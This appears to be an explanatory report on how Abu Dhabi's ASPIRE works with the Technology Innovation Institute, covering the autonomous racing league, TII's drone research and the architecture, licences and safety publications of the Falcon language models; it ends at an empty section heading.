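# ASPIRE's relations with the Technology Innovation Institute and the Falcon models

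## What are ASPIRE and the Technology Innovation Institute, and how is work meant to pass between them?

ASPIRE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) are public research organisations in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates. Both belong to the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC, "the Council"), a government body established in May 2020. TII does research in its own specialised centres, and its products include Falcon, a family of language models. ASPIRE runs competitions, manages grants, and looks for companies and agencies with problems that TII might solve. A third arm of the Council, VentureOne, turns TII's results into licences and companies.

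Most public accounts of how the three work together come from their own press offices or from interviews with their chief executives. The law that created the Council is the main exception.

### The law behind the Council

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then Ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued Law No. 14 of 2020 on 20 May that year. The law, published in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), gives the Council its own legal personality and makes it answerable to the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet. The Council replaced the Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority, according to ASPIRE's summary of the law.

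Article 4 lists eleven powers of the Council. The Council sets the emirate's priorities for research in advanced technology, and proposes policy and strategy for the Executive Council to approve. It draws up and runs research programmes, including funding programmes. It considers grant applications from academic institutions and individuals and approves the payments. It may found companies or take a share in them, set up laboratories and incubators, and accept outside investment. It also manages the commercial use of intellectual property from research that it carries out or joins. The legal definition of advanced technology is very wide, covering artificial intelligence, robotics, food, pharmaceuticals and petrochemicals, as well as academic research with no commercial aim.

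The Council now shares that field with a second body. In January 2024 Abu Dhabi created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which is responsible for policy on research, infrastructure and investment in AI, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*.

The 2020 law does not name ASPIRE, TII or VentureOne. It gives powers over grants, laboratories and companies to a single body, the Council, which later divided the work among the three. The law therefore does not require ASPIRE to bring its clients to TII, or TII to hand its inventions to VentureOne. These are management arrangements, and the Council could presumably change them without a new law. Article 8 requires the Council to report its achievements and budget to the Executive Council every three months, but the law does not require anyone to publish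 those reports. Outsiders who want to know whether a project worked have to rely on what the organisations choose to announce.

### The three arms

ATRC's timeline dates TII and ASPIRE to 2020 and VentureOne to 2022. The VentureOne date is a little uncertain, because ASPIRE's *Advanced Technology Research Council Announces New Commercialization Arm* ties the launch to the Council's first anniversary, which would suggest 2021. The Council opened three new TII centres at the same time, bringing the total to ten.

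ATRC's *Our Structure* lists the ten centres, which cover advanced materials, AI and digital science, autonomous robotics, cryptography, directed energy, quantum technology, secure systems, propulsion and space, biotechnology, and renewable and sustainable energy. In *Search for a Spanish Partner for a Bilateral R&D Project* (2025), a form for a Spanish government agency, ATRC said it had 1,300 staff, 1,100 of them in research and development. Most of those researchers presumably work at TII, which would make it far larger than ATRC's other two arms combined.

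VentureOne has the most settled description. ATRC's *About VentureOne* describes its job as earning money from the intellectual property of TII's centres, nurturing start-ups until they can sell or license their products, and attracting venture capital to those start-ups.

ASPIRE is harder to define because its official description keeps changing. The Council launched it in November 2020 as its "technology programme management pillar" (Eye of Riyadh, *Advanced Technology Research Council Announces ‘ASPIRE’*, 2020). The fuller text of the release, in Mid-East.Info's *Advanced Technology Research Council Announces ‘ASPIRE’*, describes something close to a research funder. ASPIRE would work with industry to define problems, set milestones, monitor projects, choose research partners and allocate money. It would also run contests, including the Mohamed Bin Zayed International Robotics Challenge,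 with a prize fund of US$5 million.

By April 2024 ATRC had added a second function, calling ASPIRE its "technology program management and business development arm". A third label, "innovation acceleration arm", appears in a press release that Zawya carried, most likely in November 2024, and in ASPIRE's *Driving Innovations To Product*, which dates from December 2025 or earlier.

The labels overlap in time, so they don't mark successive stages. In November 2025, ATRC's *ASPIRE* still used the wording about programme management and business development. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *ASPIRE* uses a fourth label, "technology transition pillar". In May 2026, *Inside VentureOne* (Ahmed, 2026) again used "business development arm". The safest reading is that ASPIRE took on a new role some time before April 2024 and kept its existing ones.

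The new job changed ASPIRE's relation to TII. ASPIRE now seeks customers for TII's work while also acting as a programme manager that can choose among laboratories. It managed the AED 40 million that the Council awarded to 53 research projects in 2021. ASPIRE says it also reviews current and planned research across Abu Dhabi's government entities for gaps and duplication, and makes recommendations to the emirate's leadership. The two roles are awkward to combine, because an organisation that advises the government on where research money should go also has an interest in one of the institutes that might receive it. ASPIRE's descriptions of the roles include no rule for keeping them separate.

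### From problem to product

The Council presents its arms as "One system from discovery to deployment", in the words of ATRC's *Science and Technology into Sovereign Capability*. The most detailed account of how that system should run is ASPIRE's *Business Development*, which sets out roughly these steps:

1. ASPIRE collects problem statements from clients in six priority sectors, and tries to establish what solving each problem would be worth.
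2. ASPIRE and TII propose solutions that draw on what TII can already do. They write each one up as a "use-case", which compares the proposal with the best existing technology.
3. ASPIRE and the client choose the most promising projects, write detailed proposals and sign an agreement.
4. TII develops the technology as far as a proof of concept, a trial under the client's real working conditions.
5. If the trial succeeds, the technology passes to VentureOne, and the client becomes the first customer.

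The six sectors are healthcare; sustainability, environment and energy; food and agriculture; aerospace and space; security and defence; and transport.

The last step distinguishes this from ordinary contract research. The client enters the project on the understanding that it will buy the result, so VentureOne should start with a customer. Reda Nidhakou, VentureOne's chief executive, told Computer Weekly in *Inside Abu Dhabi’s fast-track formula for deep-tech startups* that the model "replaces speculation with validation".

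ASPIRE and Nidhakou differ on when VentureOne takes over a technology. ASPIRE says VentureOne receives the technology after it has passed its trial with the client. Nidhakou says TII produces a prototype or proof of concept, and VentureOne then judges whether it can scale, pilots it with clients and designs the business. The difference matters because Nidhakou places most of the trouble at this stage. He told Computer Weekly that the hardest part is the "last mile" between a technology that works and one that a customer has installed, where many prototypes fail because nobody designed them for integration or compliance. He told Ahmed that there is a "credibility gap between proof-of-concept and procurement", and that government buyers are especially slow to move from a trial to a contract.

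There is also some doubt about how far the process starts with the client. TII's existing strengths already shape the second step, and the Spanish form starts with the technology, as is normal when selling it. In that form, ATRC describes what TII's Autonomous Robotics Research Center has built and asks for partners who could find uses for it in Spain.

ASPIRE also seeks solutions through competitions, in which TII has no reserved place. Stephane Timpano, then ASPIRE's chief executive, said in Aletihad's *From lab to market* that ASPIRE identifies a problem, invites "global and local innovators" to compete in stages to solve it, and helps to scale up whatever proves viable. The driverless racing league that ASPIRE organises is part of this work.

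### The route in practice

The first test case is an agreement with Maqta Gateway, a digital company within AD Ports Group, the Abu Dhabi ports operator. The announcement, TII's *Abu Dhabi’s Technology Innovation Institute, ASPIRE and Maqta Gateway Collaborate* (2024), has a publication date of 24 January 2024 but a dateline of 2023. The partners agreed on proof-of-concept projects on land, in the air and at sea. The two they named are unmanned ground vehicles to move general cargo of any shape and size, and self-driving water taxis to carry passengers from the city to nearby islands.

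TII and ASPIRE were to work together to help Maqta identify suitable technologies, but the announcement does not specify how they would divide the work. Timpano spoke of connecting researchers with "key customers", which fits ASPIRE's role in the official route. No trial result or follow-on order is known to have followed the signing.

The agreement with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority, signed at the emirate's third international food exhibition, is more specific about the science. According to Zawya's text, the participants include TII's centres for biotechnology, renewable and sustainable energy, and advanced materials. The topics include camel antibodies for diagnosis and treatment, alternative animal proteins, freshwater production on farms, dustproof coatings for greenhouses, and building materials made from agricultural waste. The authority contributes its expertise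 as a regulator. ASPIRE's contribution is much vaguer, since Timpano said only that its mission was "to enable partnerships". The announcement gives no budget, timetable or success criterion. The topics match the three centres' specialities so closely that it is hard to tell whether the authority brought problems to TII or chose from a list of what TII could offer.

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, provides the best evidence that a client relationship can develop. On 16 January 2025 it signed its first research agreement with the two arms, announced in TII's *ATRC Entities and ADNOC Sign Landmark R&D Partnership* (2025). The project applies TII's quantum sensors, which can detect very small changes in magnetic fields, to carbon storage and batteries. Shifts in the magnetic or electrical properties of a storage site could help to reveal a leak. A working battery generates a magnetic field,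 and the researchers hope to use it to predict how much life the battery has left. This would help to sort used batteries for reuse or recycling.

TII's role in the project is fairly clear, as is that of ADNOC, whose chief technology officer offered the company as a "testbed". ASPIRE's role, described as "strategic vision", is less clear. No findings from either part of the project are known.

The January agreement also included plans for joint work on robotics, and in November 2025 the same three partners announced a pilot of coordinated drone fleets for ADNOC's crisis centre (TII, 2025). Drones at ADNOC's sites would send live video to headquarters, and long-range drones would cover the rest of the country. In a large disaster, a "mothership" would release a fleet to search for stranded people. TII was to develop the system with ADNOC, "supported by ASPIRE". ADNOC would consider full adoption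 only if the proof of concept succeeded.

This closely matches the fourth step of the official route, with a real condition attached. The client signed a second agreement within ten months, so it presumably found the first one worthwhile. The Emirates Nuclear Energy Company made the same kind of arrangement in January 2026, when it agreed to test drone patrols with TII, again with ASPIRE in support, according to Aletihad's *ENEC, TII, ASPIRE collaborate on autonomous aerial systems* (2026).

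The Maqta, agriculture and ADNOC announcements do not mention VentureOne, which fits ASPIRE's account that VentureOne should enter only after a successful trial. These projects therefore show only the earlier part of the process and leave VentureOne's role untested. None of the announcements commits the client to buying anything, although ASPIRE describes an understanding that the client will buy as part of the model.

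Technology does get from TII to the market through VentureOne. Four companies had come out of the Council by May 2025, and Nabat, which uses drones and AI to replant mangroves, is the closest to a complete example. ATRC lists it among the successes of TII's robotics centre, with a plan to restore 26,000 hectares over seven and a half years for the Environment Agency – Abu Dhabi, and Ahmed reports that the agency has given it a multi-year contract. Nabat therefore has a TII technology, a VentureOne company and a client, but neither account credits ASPIRE with finding the client.

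Few projects get through the second half of the route either. In the same form, ATRC counted 142 "solutions" since 2020, compared with those four companies, at technology readiness level 4 or higher, which means they had at least been validated in the laboratory. Some of the rest may reach customers through licences or partnerships. For example, VentureOne has engaged Unikie and Solita to deploy TII's secure drone technology in Europe, Teletimes International reported. Nidhakou defends the small number of companies as deliberate, and told Ahmed that VentureOne had recently cut more than 100 opportunities to about five candidates.

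Not every project needs ASPIRE at the start. The defence group EDGE signed an agreement with TII, SteerAI (VentureOne's vehicle autonomy company) and the robot maker Micropolis to pilot driverless transport within and between factories. SDArabia's *EDGE, TII, Micropolis, and SteerAI to Deploy Advanced Autonomous Logistics Platform* does not list ASPIRE among the signatories. The laboratory, the company that sells its technology and an industrial client all signed before the pilot began.

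## How does the Technology Innovation Institute take part in the competitions that ASPIRE runs?

Racing is the most public part of ASPIRE and TII's shared work. ASPIRE organises the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), a series for driverless cars and drones. TII developed technology used in the cars and also enters its own team, TII Racing.

Besides the Mohamed Bin Zayed International Robotics Challenge, ASPIRE has sponsored contests run by XPRIZE, an American foundation that offers large prizes for solving technical problems. It is unclear whether TII competed in any of these, supplied equipment or helped with the judging.

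### The cars and their software

The league gives every team the same car, and each team writes the software that drives it. The car is a Dallara Super Formula SF23, a single-seater from a Japanese racing series, with electronics in place of the driver. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026), by the Technical University of Munich (TUM) team that won the first race, gives the fullest technical description. It lists four radars, seven cameras and three lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. The lidar model is called "Falcon" but is unrelated to TII's language models. Other instruments measure acceleration, rotation and speed over the ground. The software runs on board on a 16-core processor and an Nvidia graphics card.

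A satellite receiver locates the car to within about 3 to 5 centimetres, according to *A2RL Vmax* (Klemp, Ebner and colleagues, 2026), but the signal often fails under the bridges at Yas Marina, Abu Dhabi's Formula 1 circuit. When it does, TUM's software matches lidar and radar readings against a map the team made beforehand. After locating the car and its rivals, the software plans a path and an emergency alternative, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes.

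The planner also has to allow for grip, which can vary by 50 per cent or more around a track. TUM divides the circuit into small cells and gives each one a multiplier, θ. In each cell, the car may accelerate, brake or corner at up to θ times its general limit for that speed. The planner penalises or discards any path that exceeds this.

Eight teams competed for US$2.25 million at the first event, in April 2024. They ran time trials and two-car duels before a final between the four fastest. Nobody could touch a car once an official session had begun, so the software had to handle cold, slippery tyres without human help. TUM won on the last lap, when the leading car, from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (Unimore), slowed and stopped.

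### How TII's technology reached the cars

The idea for the league came from inside TII. Tom McCarthy, ASPIRE's chief technology officer, told Pickering (2024) that colleagues in TII's AI and robotics centres had been looking for a way to enter motorsport. They wanted a platform for experiments that the public could also watch.

Several organisations then built the autonomy stack, the sensors, computers and software that let the car drive itself. The Italian firm Danisi Engineering worked with ASPIRE and Dallara on the hardware. Wood (2024), in *TUM wins inaugural Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League*, credits TII with developing the "racing stacks" in the cars. Together, the two accounts suggest that TII mostly handled software and integration, though neither gives an exact division of the work. Each team received a basic program with its car and could build on it or replace it. TUM describes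 its own software for every main driving task, so TII's code probably had little effect on how the winning car drove.

By November 2024 VentureOne had launched SteerAI, a vehicle autonomy company that serves logistics and defence with software developed by TII. The league adopted SteerAI's kit that month, according to a press release carried by Zawya. The kit had already been tested in Italy and was next used in a demonstration at Suzuka in Japan against Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver. Timpano, ASPIRE's chief executive, called the kit the "backbone" of the car.

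In this case technology did pass from TII through VentureOne to a user, but the client was ASPIRE's own league, not an outside company or agency as in the official route. The announcement gives no price, so it is unclear whether the league paid. Even if it did, an order from a sister organisation is weak evidence of demand from outside buyers. SteerAI did gain a demanding public test, and Timpano said that work with the Council's other arms helped to prepare such technology for the wider market.

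The 2025 car, the EAV-25, kept the Dallara chassis but had a completely new autonomous system, which the league developed with SteerAI. Alexander Winkler, the league's head of sporting, said in Inc. Arabia's *Inside The Cockpit-Free Car* that SteerAI's role had grown beyond perception into "behavior modeling and control logic", including planning trajectories and executing overtakes.

That is a surprising thing for a supplier to provide, because the teams are supposed to be competing at planning and overtaking. The same article describes the common software as "basic", so Winkler most likely meant a default layer that teams could override. The distinction matters for fairness, because the more driving the common software does, the more a team gains from knowing it from the inside.

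SteerAI has stayed with the league since then. Bernama's *From Abu Dhabi to Imola* (2026), which announces the 2026 season, lists SteerAI first among the supporters.

### TII Racing's record in cars

Accounts of TII's part in the 2024 event seem to conflict. Hoffmann and colleagues name eight competitors, none of them TII: TUM, Unimore, PoliMOVE, Constructor University, Code19 Racing, Fly Eagle, HUMDA and Kinetiz. But TII's *Inside TII Racing Team’s Journey to A2RL Season 2* calls 2025 the team's second season, and one of its engineers recalls running beside Kvyat in 2024.

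Both accounts are right about what happened on the track. TII's car ran in a separate "AI vs Human" race, which Wood says Kvyat won by 10.38 seconds, and the TII engineer calls the run a "public demo". TII therefore took part in the event without competing for the championship.

The A2RL Vmax dataset from that season fits this reading, because all eight competing teams pooled their recordings to make it and TII is not one of the contributors. The dataset has 28,791 lidar scans in which professional annotators marked the positions of other race cars. It is useful because ordinary driving datasets concentrate on nearby traffic at moderate speeds, while almost half the cars marked in A2RL Vmax are more than 80 metres away. A car at 200 metres may return as few as ten laser points.

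The league has since promoted the contest with Kvyat, announcing in 2026 that the gap between machine and professional driver shrank from 10 seconds in 2024 to 1.58 seconds in 2025. TUM (2025) gives the 2025 times as 59.13 seconds for its car and 57.5 for Kvyat. These figures don't show how much TII's own software improved, because the 2024 car ran TII's software, the 2025 car ran TUM's, and the 2025 race probably used a shorter layout of the circuit.

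TII Racing's first championship season was 2025. It began with a series of simulated races, in which Automobile Magazine's *Thrilling finish to A2RL SIM-Sprint as teams gear up* (2025) lists the team sixth and Kinetiz as the winner. Six of the season's eleven teams reached the real final in November, where TUM won, TII Racing came second and PoliMOVE, from Milan, came third, according to Inc. Arabia's *A2RL Season 2 Delivers World’s First Six-Car Autonomous Grand Final* (2025).

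Some of that improvement came from other teams' troubles. According to the motoring site Motor283, TII Racing started fourth, behind TUM, Unimore and Kinetiz. Unimore retired after brushing a car that had stopped in a corner, and Kinetiz spun. Those two incidents could account for both places TII Racing gained. Avoiding trouble for 20 laps was still an achievement, since half the field failed to.

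TII Racing, the runner-up, was then missing from the league's first race abroad, at Imola in Italy in September 2026. Awan (2026) reported in *Autonomous racing series A2RL to make international debut at Imola* that TUM, Unimore and PoliMOVE had qualified through their 2025 performances, while Kinetiz and Constructor had to go through qualifying events. Neither that report nor the league's own announcement mentions TII Racing. A promotional text in The Race's *A2RL's five-car autonomous race at Imola* describes the grid as the top five from the Abu Dhabi final, which cannot be right if the runner-up was absent. TII may have withdrawn, or the league may have left it out.

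Kinetiz won at Imola after the two leading cars collided. It is a joint entry by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the UAE technology company K2 and Alp Autonomy, according to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026).

### TII Racing's record in drones

As in the car races, teams in the league's first drone championship, in April 2025, used identical equipment. ASPIRE's league and the Drone Champions League supplied the drones and offered US$1 million in prizes. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a cheap motion sensor, which provided roughly the information that a human pilot gets through video goggles. The course had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and the rules banned external systems for tracking the drones.

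MAVLab, a team from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, won three of the four events: the time trial, the drag race and the knockout against human pilots. TII Racing won the other, in which four drones raced at the same time. KAIST, a South Korean university, came second and MAVLab third. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) attribute MAVLab's third place to a lack of collision avoidance, and say that their drone flew more than twice as fast as the slowest drones.

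At the second championship, in January 2026, TII Racing set the fastest lap, at 12.032 seconds, and reached a best-of-nine final against Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion. Dajani (2026) reported in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that the score was 4–4 when TII's drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at TII, said the difference was that Kim could recover after knocking his drone off course, while TII's drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with the camera, and that another drone flying close by could disturb the sensors enough to cause a loss of control.

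### The research behind the drones

Kim already knew TII's drones well because he had been the main human opponent in *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025), a study by TII's Autonomous Robotics Research Center. The study tested whether a drone could match professional pilots outside a laboratory full of tracking cameras.

The drone's software first uses one neural network to find each gate in the camera image and a second to find the gate's four inner corners. Together, the networks take 24 to 30 milliseconds per frame.

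The corners help to correct the drone's sense of where it is. A stereo camera estimates its movement from one moment to the next, but small errors add up and the estimate drifts away from the true position. Since the software knows the size of a gate and its place on the track, it can use the four corners to calculate where the drone must be. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, then updates the estimated drift. In simplified form:

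new drift estimate = old estimate + K × (drift implied by the gate − old estimate)

The weight K is larger when the gate measurement is more reliable. Another filter combines the corrected position with readings from a motion sensor, which arrive 500 times a second. Bosello and colleagues found that this smoothing was essential because, in earlier versions, the estimated position jumped suddenly, which made the drone unstable and led to crashes.

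The last part is model predictive control. Before the flight, a program calculates the fastest feasible path through the gates. In the air, the controller repeatedly predicts how the drone will respond to possible commands and chooses those that keep the drone closest to the path. To allow for the delay between a command and the motors' response, it works from where the drone will be when the command takes effect.

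The team first tested the system in an arena with motion-capture cameras. Using only its own sensors, the drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap against Kim's 4.71, but Kim's best lap was faster, at 3.84 seconds against 4.40. The averages are weak evidence of who was faster, because the drone flew only six laps this way and Kim flew 196, including one that took nearly 16 seconds.

The more important test took place in a hangar without tracking equipment. The paper's comparison with earlier research lists the best laps there as 5.60 seconds for the drone and 5.04 for Kim, but its detailed results list 5.92 and 5.05, with no explanation for the difference. Kim was faster in both sets of figures and also on average, but the drone was far more consistent. The drone crashed four times and Kim twice. Three of the drone's crashes were collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them. TII later lost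 the January 2026 final because of the same weakness.

The hangar was also an easier setting than a championship. TII's researchers measured the gates' positions with a precise instrument and trained the vision system on pictures of the hangar, and their drone had a stereo camera. The 2025 championship allowed one ordinary camera and no precise measurement of the track. *On Your Own* therefore shows what the centre can do in drone racing but does not explain how TII Racing's competition drone worked.

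### Can TII compete fairly?

The first reason for concern is TII's early access to the cars. Its engineers developed the stack for the 2024 season and ran a car at Yas Marina more than a year before TII Racing's first championship final. The common software that SteerAI supplies also comes from TII. According to A2RL's *TII Racing*, the team principal is Giovanni Pau, technical director of the robotics centre, whose staff helped devise the league. The press contact for the league's 2026 announcement also had a TII email address.

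*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the drone that every team received in April 2025. It had the same Nvidia computer on the same carrier board, the same model of motion sensor, and flight-control firmware from the same family as the research drone that TII had been flying in public since 2024. TII's engineers would have found much of it familiar, but the overlap doesn't prove that TII designed the race drone or knew the specification early, because these are all commercial parts that any drone builder might choose.

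However, the teams race with identical hardware, and the league has tried to share knowledge of it. Before the first race, Pickering reported that data from the prototype cars would go to all the teams. The A2RL Vmax dataset is open to newcomers, and TII has published its own recordings of drone flights. KAIST's team used some of these recordings to choose its navigation software, and then came third in the time trial, ahead of TII Racing.

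The results are the best evidence against a decisive advantage for TII. Outsiders won all three car races up to and including Imola, and Delft dominated the first drone championship. A smaller advantage is much harder to rule out, because TII Racing started only one of those car races, in which it came second. If inside knowledge saved a second a lap, nobody could detect it from a single race decided by a stopped car and a spin.

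Published rules could answer some of the doubts. The league has a rulebook, which went through five versions during the 2025 simulated series as teams found loopholes, and stewards issued penalties and heard formal protests, according to Bridge Classic Cars' *Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League SIM-Sprint Results*. Entry has been less formal. McCarthy told Pickering that ASPIRE chose the first teams by spending six months building relationships with organisations it already trusted to be capable, rather than by judging written applications. That was a sensible way to start a risky new sport, but it left the choice of competitors to the organiser's discretion. TII Racing's unexplained absence from Imola suggests that entry still depends partly on discretion, though that case hardly looks like favouritism.

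Testing time matters more. The five Imola teams had nine days of physical testing before the race, according to *A2RL holds Europe's first multi-car autonomous race at Imola* (Awan, 2026). An official allowance is fair only if it covers all the relevant driving. TII's engineers could also learn about the car while developing or testing the common stack, and it is unclear whether the league counts that work against TII Racing's allowance or keeps the people who do it apart from the race team. A log of each team's track hours, including development runs, would largely settle the question.

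It is also unclear whether TII Racing is allowed to keep prize money. If it is, some of the advertised US$2.25 million could go to another arm of the Council that runs the league, leaving less for outside teams.

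## Does ASPIRE have any part in the Falcon language models?

ASPIRE has no known part in Falcon. TII builds and licenses the models, and AI71, a company that the Council set up with VentureOne, sells products based on them. The Council has signed agreements with foreign governments to promote Falcon. ASPIRE and TII work together in the racing league, so the lack of any known collaboration on Falcon suggests that ASPIRE isn't involved. This is not conclusive, because ASPIRE's job includes finding clients for TII, and it could do some of that work without announcing it.

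### Who builds Falcon

Large language models like Falcon learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise documents and write. TII announced the first Falcon model, Falcon 40B, in 2023. The "40B" refers to its 40 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The launch release, carried by Zawya (2023), credits the AI Cross-Center Unit, a team in TII's AI and Digital Science Research Center that had already built an Arabic model called Noor. The team trained Falcon 40B on one trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and reported using 75 per cent of the computing that OpenAI's GPT-3 needed.

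Much of the early work concerned data. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes experiments in which models trained on web text alone could outperform models trained on curated collections. TII released Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, in September 2023. It then turned to smaller models, including the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2 in May 2024 and Falcon 3 that December.

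In 2025, TII separately developed an Arabic model, Falcon Arabic, and a new internal design, Falcon-H1. It made Falcon Arabic by adding 32,000 Arabic tokens to the vocabulary of a Falcon 3 model and training it further on text originally written in Arabic, avoiding machine translations. In January 2026, TII combined the two lines of work in three models, described in its *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026).

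The newest models date from October 2026, as reported in Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026):

- Falcon-Emirati, with 7 billion parameters, handles the Emirati dialect. TII built it on Falcon-H1 Arabic, using Emirati texts, material about local heritage and synthetic data.
- Falcon-ASR, with 1.6 billion parameters, turns speech into text in standard Arabic, Emirati dialect, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese.
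- Falcon OCR Arabic extracts text, tables and formulas from images of Arabic documents.

The same research centre is still responsible for the Falcon models. Its chief researcher, Hakim Hacid, said in Al Bayan's *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that Falcon-Emirati addressed the problem that a model could recognise the words of the dialect but misinterpret what the speaker meant. Alsuwaidi (2026), in the dialect model's technical post, *Falcon-Emirati*, and Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru (2026), in the speech model's technical post, *Introducing Falcon ASR*, all publish as lead authors under TII's name.

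### How Falcon-H1 works

Most language models are transformers, which process text using a mechanism called attention. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones and draws most heavily on those that are relevant. This is good for recalling exact details, but doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

A state-space model keeps a running summary instead. The summary, called the hidden state, has a fixed size, and the model updates it after every token. TII had already built a model that used no attention at all, *Falcon Mamba* (2024). For Falcon-H1 it used a later state-space design, Mamba-2, alongside attention. The technical report, *Falcon-H1* (2025), gives the update rule, which in simplified form is:

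new state = A × old state + B × Δ × input

output = C × new state + D × input

A is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old state the model keeps. B and Δ control what the model writes into the state and how strongly. C controls what it reads out, and D lets some of the input pass straight through. The model recalculates A, B, C and Δ for each token, so it can keep an important name in the state and let a filler word fade. If A stayed at 0.9, a token's influence on the state would fall to about 35 per cent of its original strength after ten more tokens.

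The computation per token doesn't grow as the text gets longer. But a state of fixed size cannot hold everything, so the model may lose details that attention would have retrieved.

Each layer of Falcon-H1 uses both attention and a state-space part. The two receive the same input and run in parallel, and the model joins their outputs. The result then goes through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard network that processes each token separately.

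TII's researchers trained test models of about 1.2 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens to decide how much of each part to use. They divided the models' internal channels into eight shares and tried all 21 ways of splitting them among the state-space part, attention and the MLP. Giving more shares to attention made the models clearly worse at predicting text, while moving shares between the other two mattered much less. The researchers also tried running the parts in different orders. The best design gave two shares to the state-space part, one to attention and five to the MLP, and the final models roughly follow that ratio.

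One share was the smallest amount of attention the researchers tried, so the experiment doesn't show whether less would have been better. It also measured how well the models predicted ordinary training text, which may understate the value of attention, since its main strength is finding one exact detail in a long document.

During training, developers often pack several unrelated documents into one long sequence, and the hidden state would carry information from one into the next. TII prevented this by forcing A almost to zero at the start of each document, which clears the state.

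The finished family has six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters. The two largest can take in up to 256,000 tokens at once, and the smallest only 16,000. The design seems to make long answers faster to produce. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter version trained for step-by-step reasoning, TII's researchers compared its speed with that of Qwen3-8B, a transformer from the Chinese company Alibaba. Falcon produced between 20 and 100 per cent more text in the same time when answers were long and the computer was handling many requests at once. The comparison measured only speed, and the researchers made it fairer by choosing the best hardware settings for each model.

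### Where Falcon stands among open-weight models

The Falcon models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run them under TII's terms. In 2023, Falcon 40B briefly topped the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It overtook Meta's LLaMA, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Falcon Ascends* reported.

Falcon no longer competes to be the strongest open-weight model. *Falcon-H1* reports that its 34-billion-parameter model matched or beat Qwen3-32B, which is slightly smaller, and Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B, which are about twice its size. These rivals all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to Falcon's position at the end of 2026, when the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hacid said in TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* that the institute had deliberately prioritized efficiency over scale.

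Falcon's strongest reported results are in Arabic. According to TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size*, Falcon-H1 Arabic ranked first on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of much larger Llama and Qwen models. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 per cent on a test of Emirati expressions, heritage and poetry, higher than every other open model that TII evaluated. This evidence is weaker because TII's own team created the test, which it introduced in *Alyah*, and the test may have the same gaps as the model.

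Falcon also has competitors in Abu Dhabi. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Horizon in September 2026 (Combs, 2026, *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*). "Fully open" usually means that the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the model, which is more than the Technology Innovation Institute does for Falcon. In October the university and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42 released Jais 3, an Arabic model that covers dialects from 19 countries (Arafa, 2026, *Talking your language*). There is no known independent comparison of Jais 3 with the newest Falcon models.

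### From a 10 per cent fee to free use

TII first planned to earn money directly from Falcon's users. Its May 2023 licence (TII, 2023) required anyone who wanted to use Falcon commercially to apply for permission. The default fee was 10 per cent of annual revenue attributable to Falcon above US$1 million, so a company that earned US$3 million a year from a Falcon product would have owed US$200,000.

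The fee lasted less than a month. On 31 May, TII moved Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows free commercial use. *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (TII, 2023) attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI".

Later models came with more conditions. Falcon 180B was free to use, but a company that wanted to host it as a service for others might need a separate agreement with TII. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2023) described that licence as "based on" Apache 2.0, which is only partly right, because TII had added its own restrictions. Falcon 2 is free to use under TII's licence (2024), but users must follow an acceptable-use policy that TII can change at any time. Public statements about a model built on Falcon 2 must also credit TII's technology.

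*Falcon-H1* calls its licence "permissive" and refers readers to the same page of terms, so its conditions are presumably similar. TII often describes Falcon as open source, but the Falcon 2 licence releases the model only in "object" form, meaning the trained model without the data and code used to produce it.

These licences are some of the firmest evidence about ASPIRE because they are legal documents rather than publicity. They name TII as the organisation that grants permission, and applications for commercial use and hosting went to TII's sales and partnership addresses. ASPIRE had no stated part in either process.

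### What TII publishes on safety

TII publishes much more about what Falcon can do than about how it might cause harm. The Falcon 3 version of TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) bans using the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors or other living beings, spread falsehoods to harm people, or defame or harass others. These rules apply to users, so they don't show whether Falcon would refuse a harmful request.

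*New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors* lists AraTrust, a set of Arabic multiple-choice questions about trustworthiness, among the benchmarks for Falcon Arabic. This is the closest thing to a published safety test, but a model can choose the right answers on it and still help a user who asks for something dangerous. No known TII report covers whether Falcon models could assist with cyberattacks or weapons, or how easily users can remove their safeguards. This gap is significant for open-weight models because TII cannot recall or monitor downloaded copies.

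### The money and the customers

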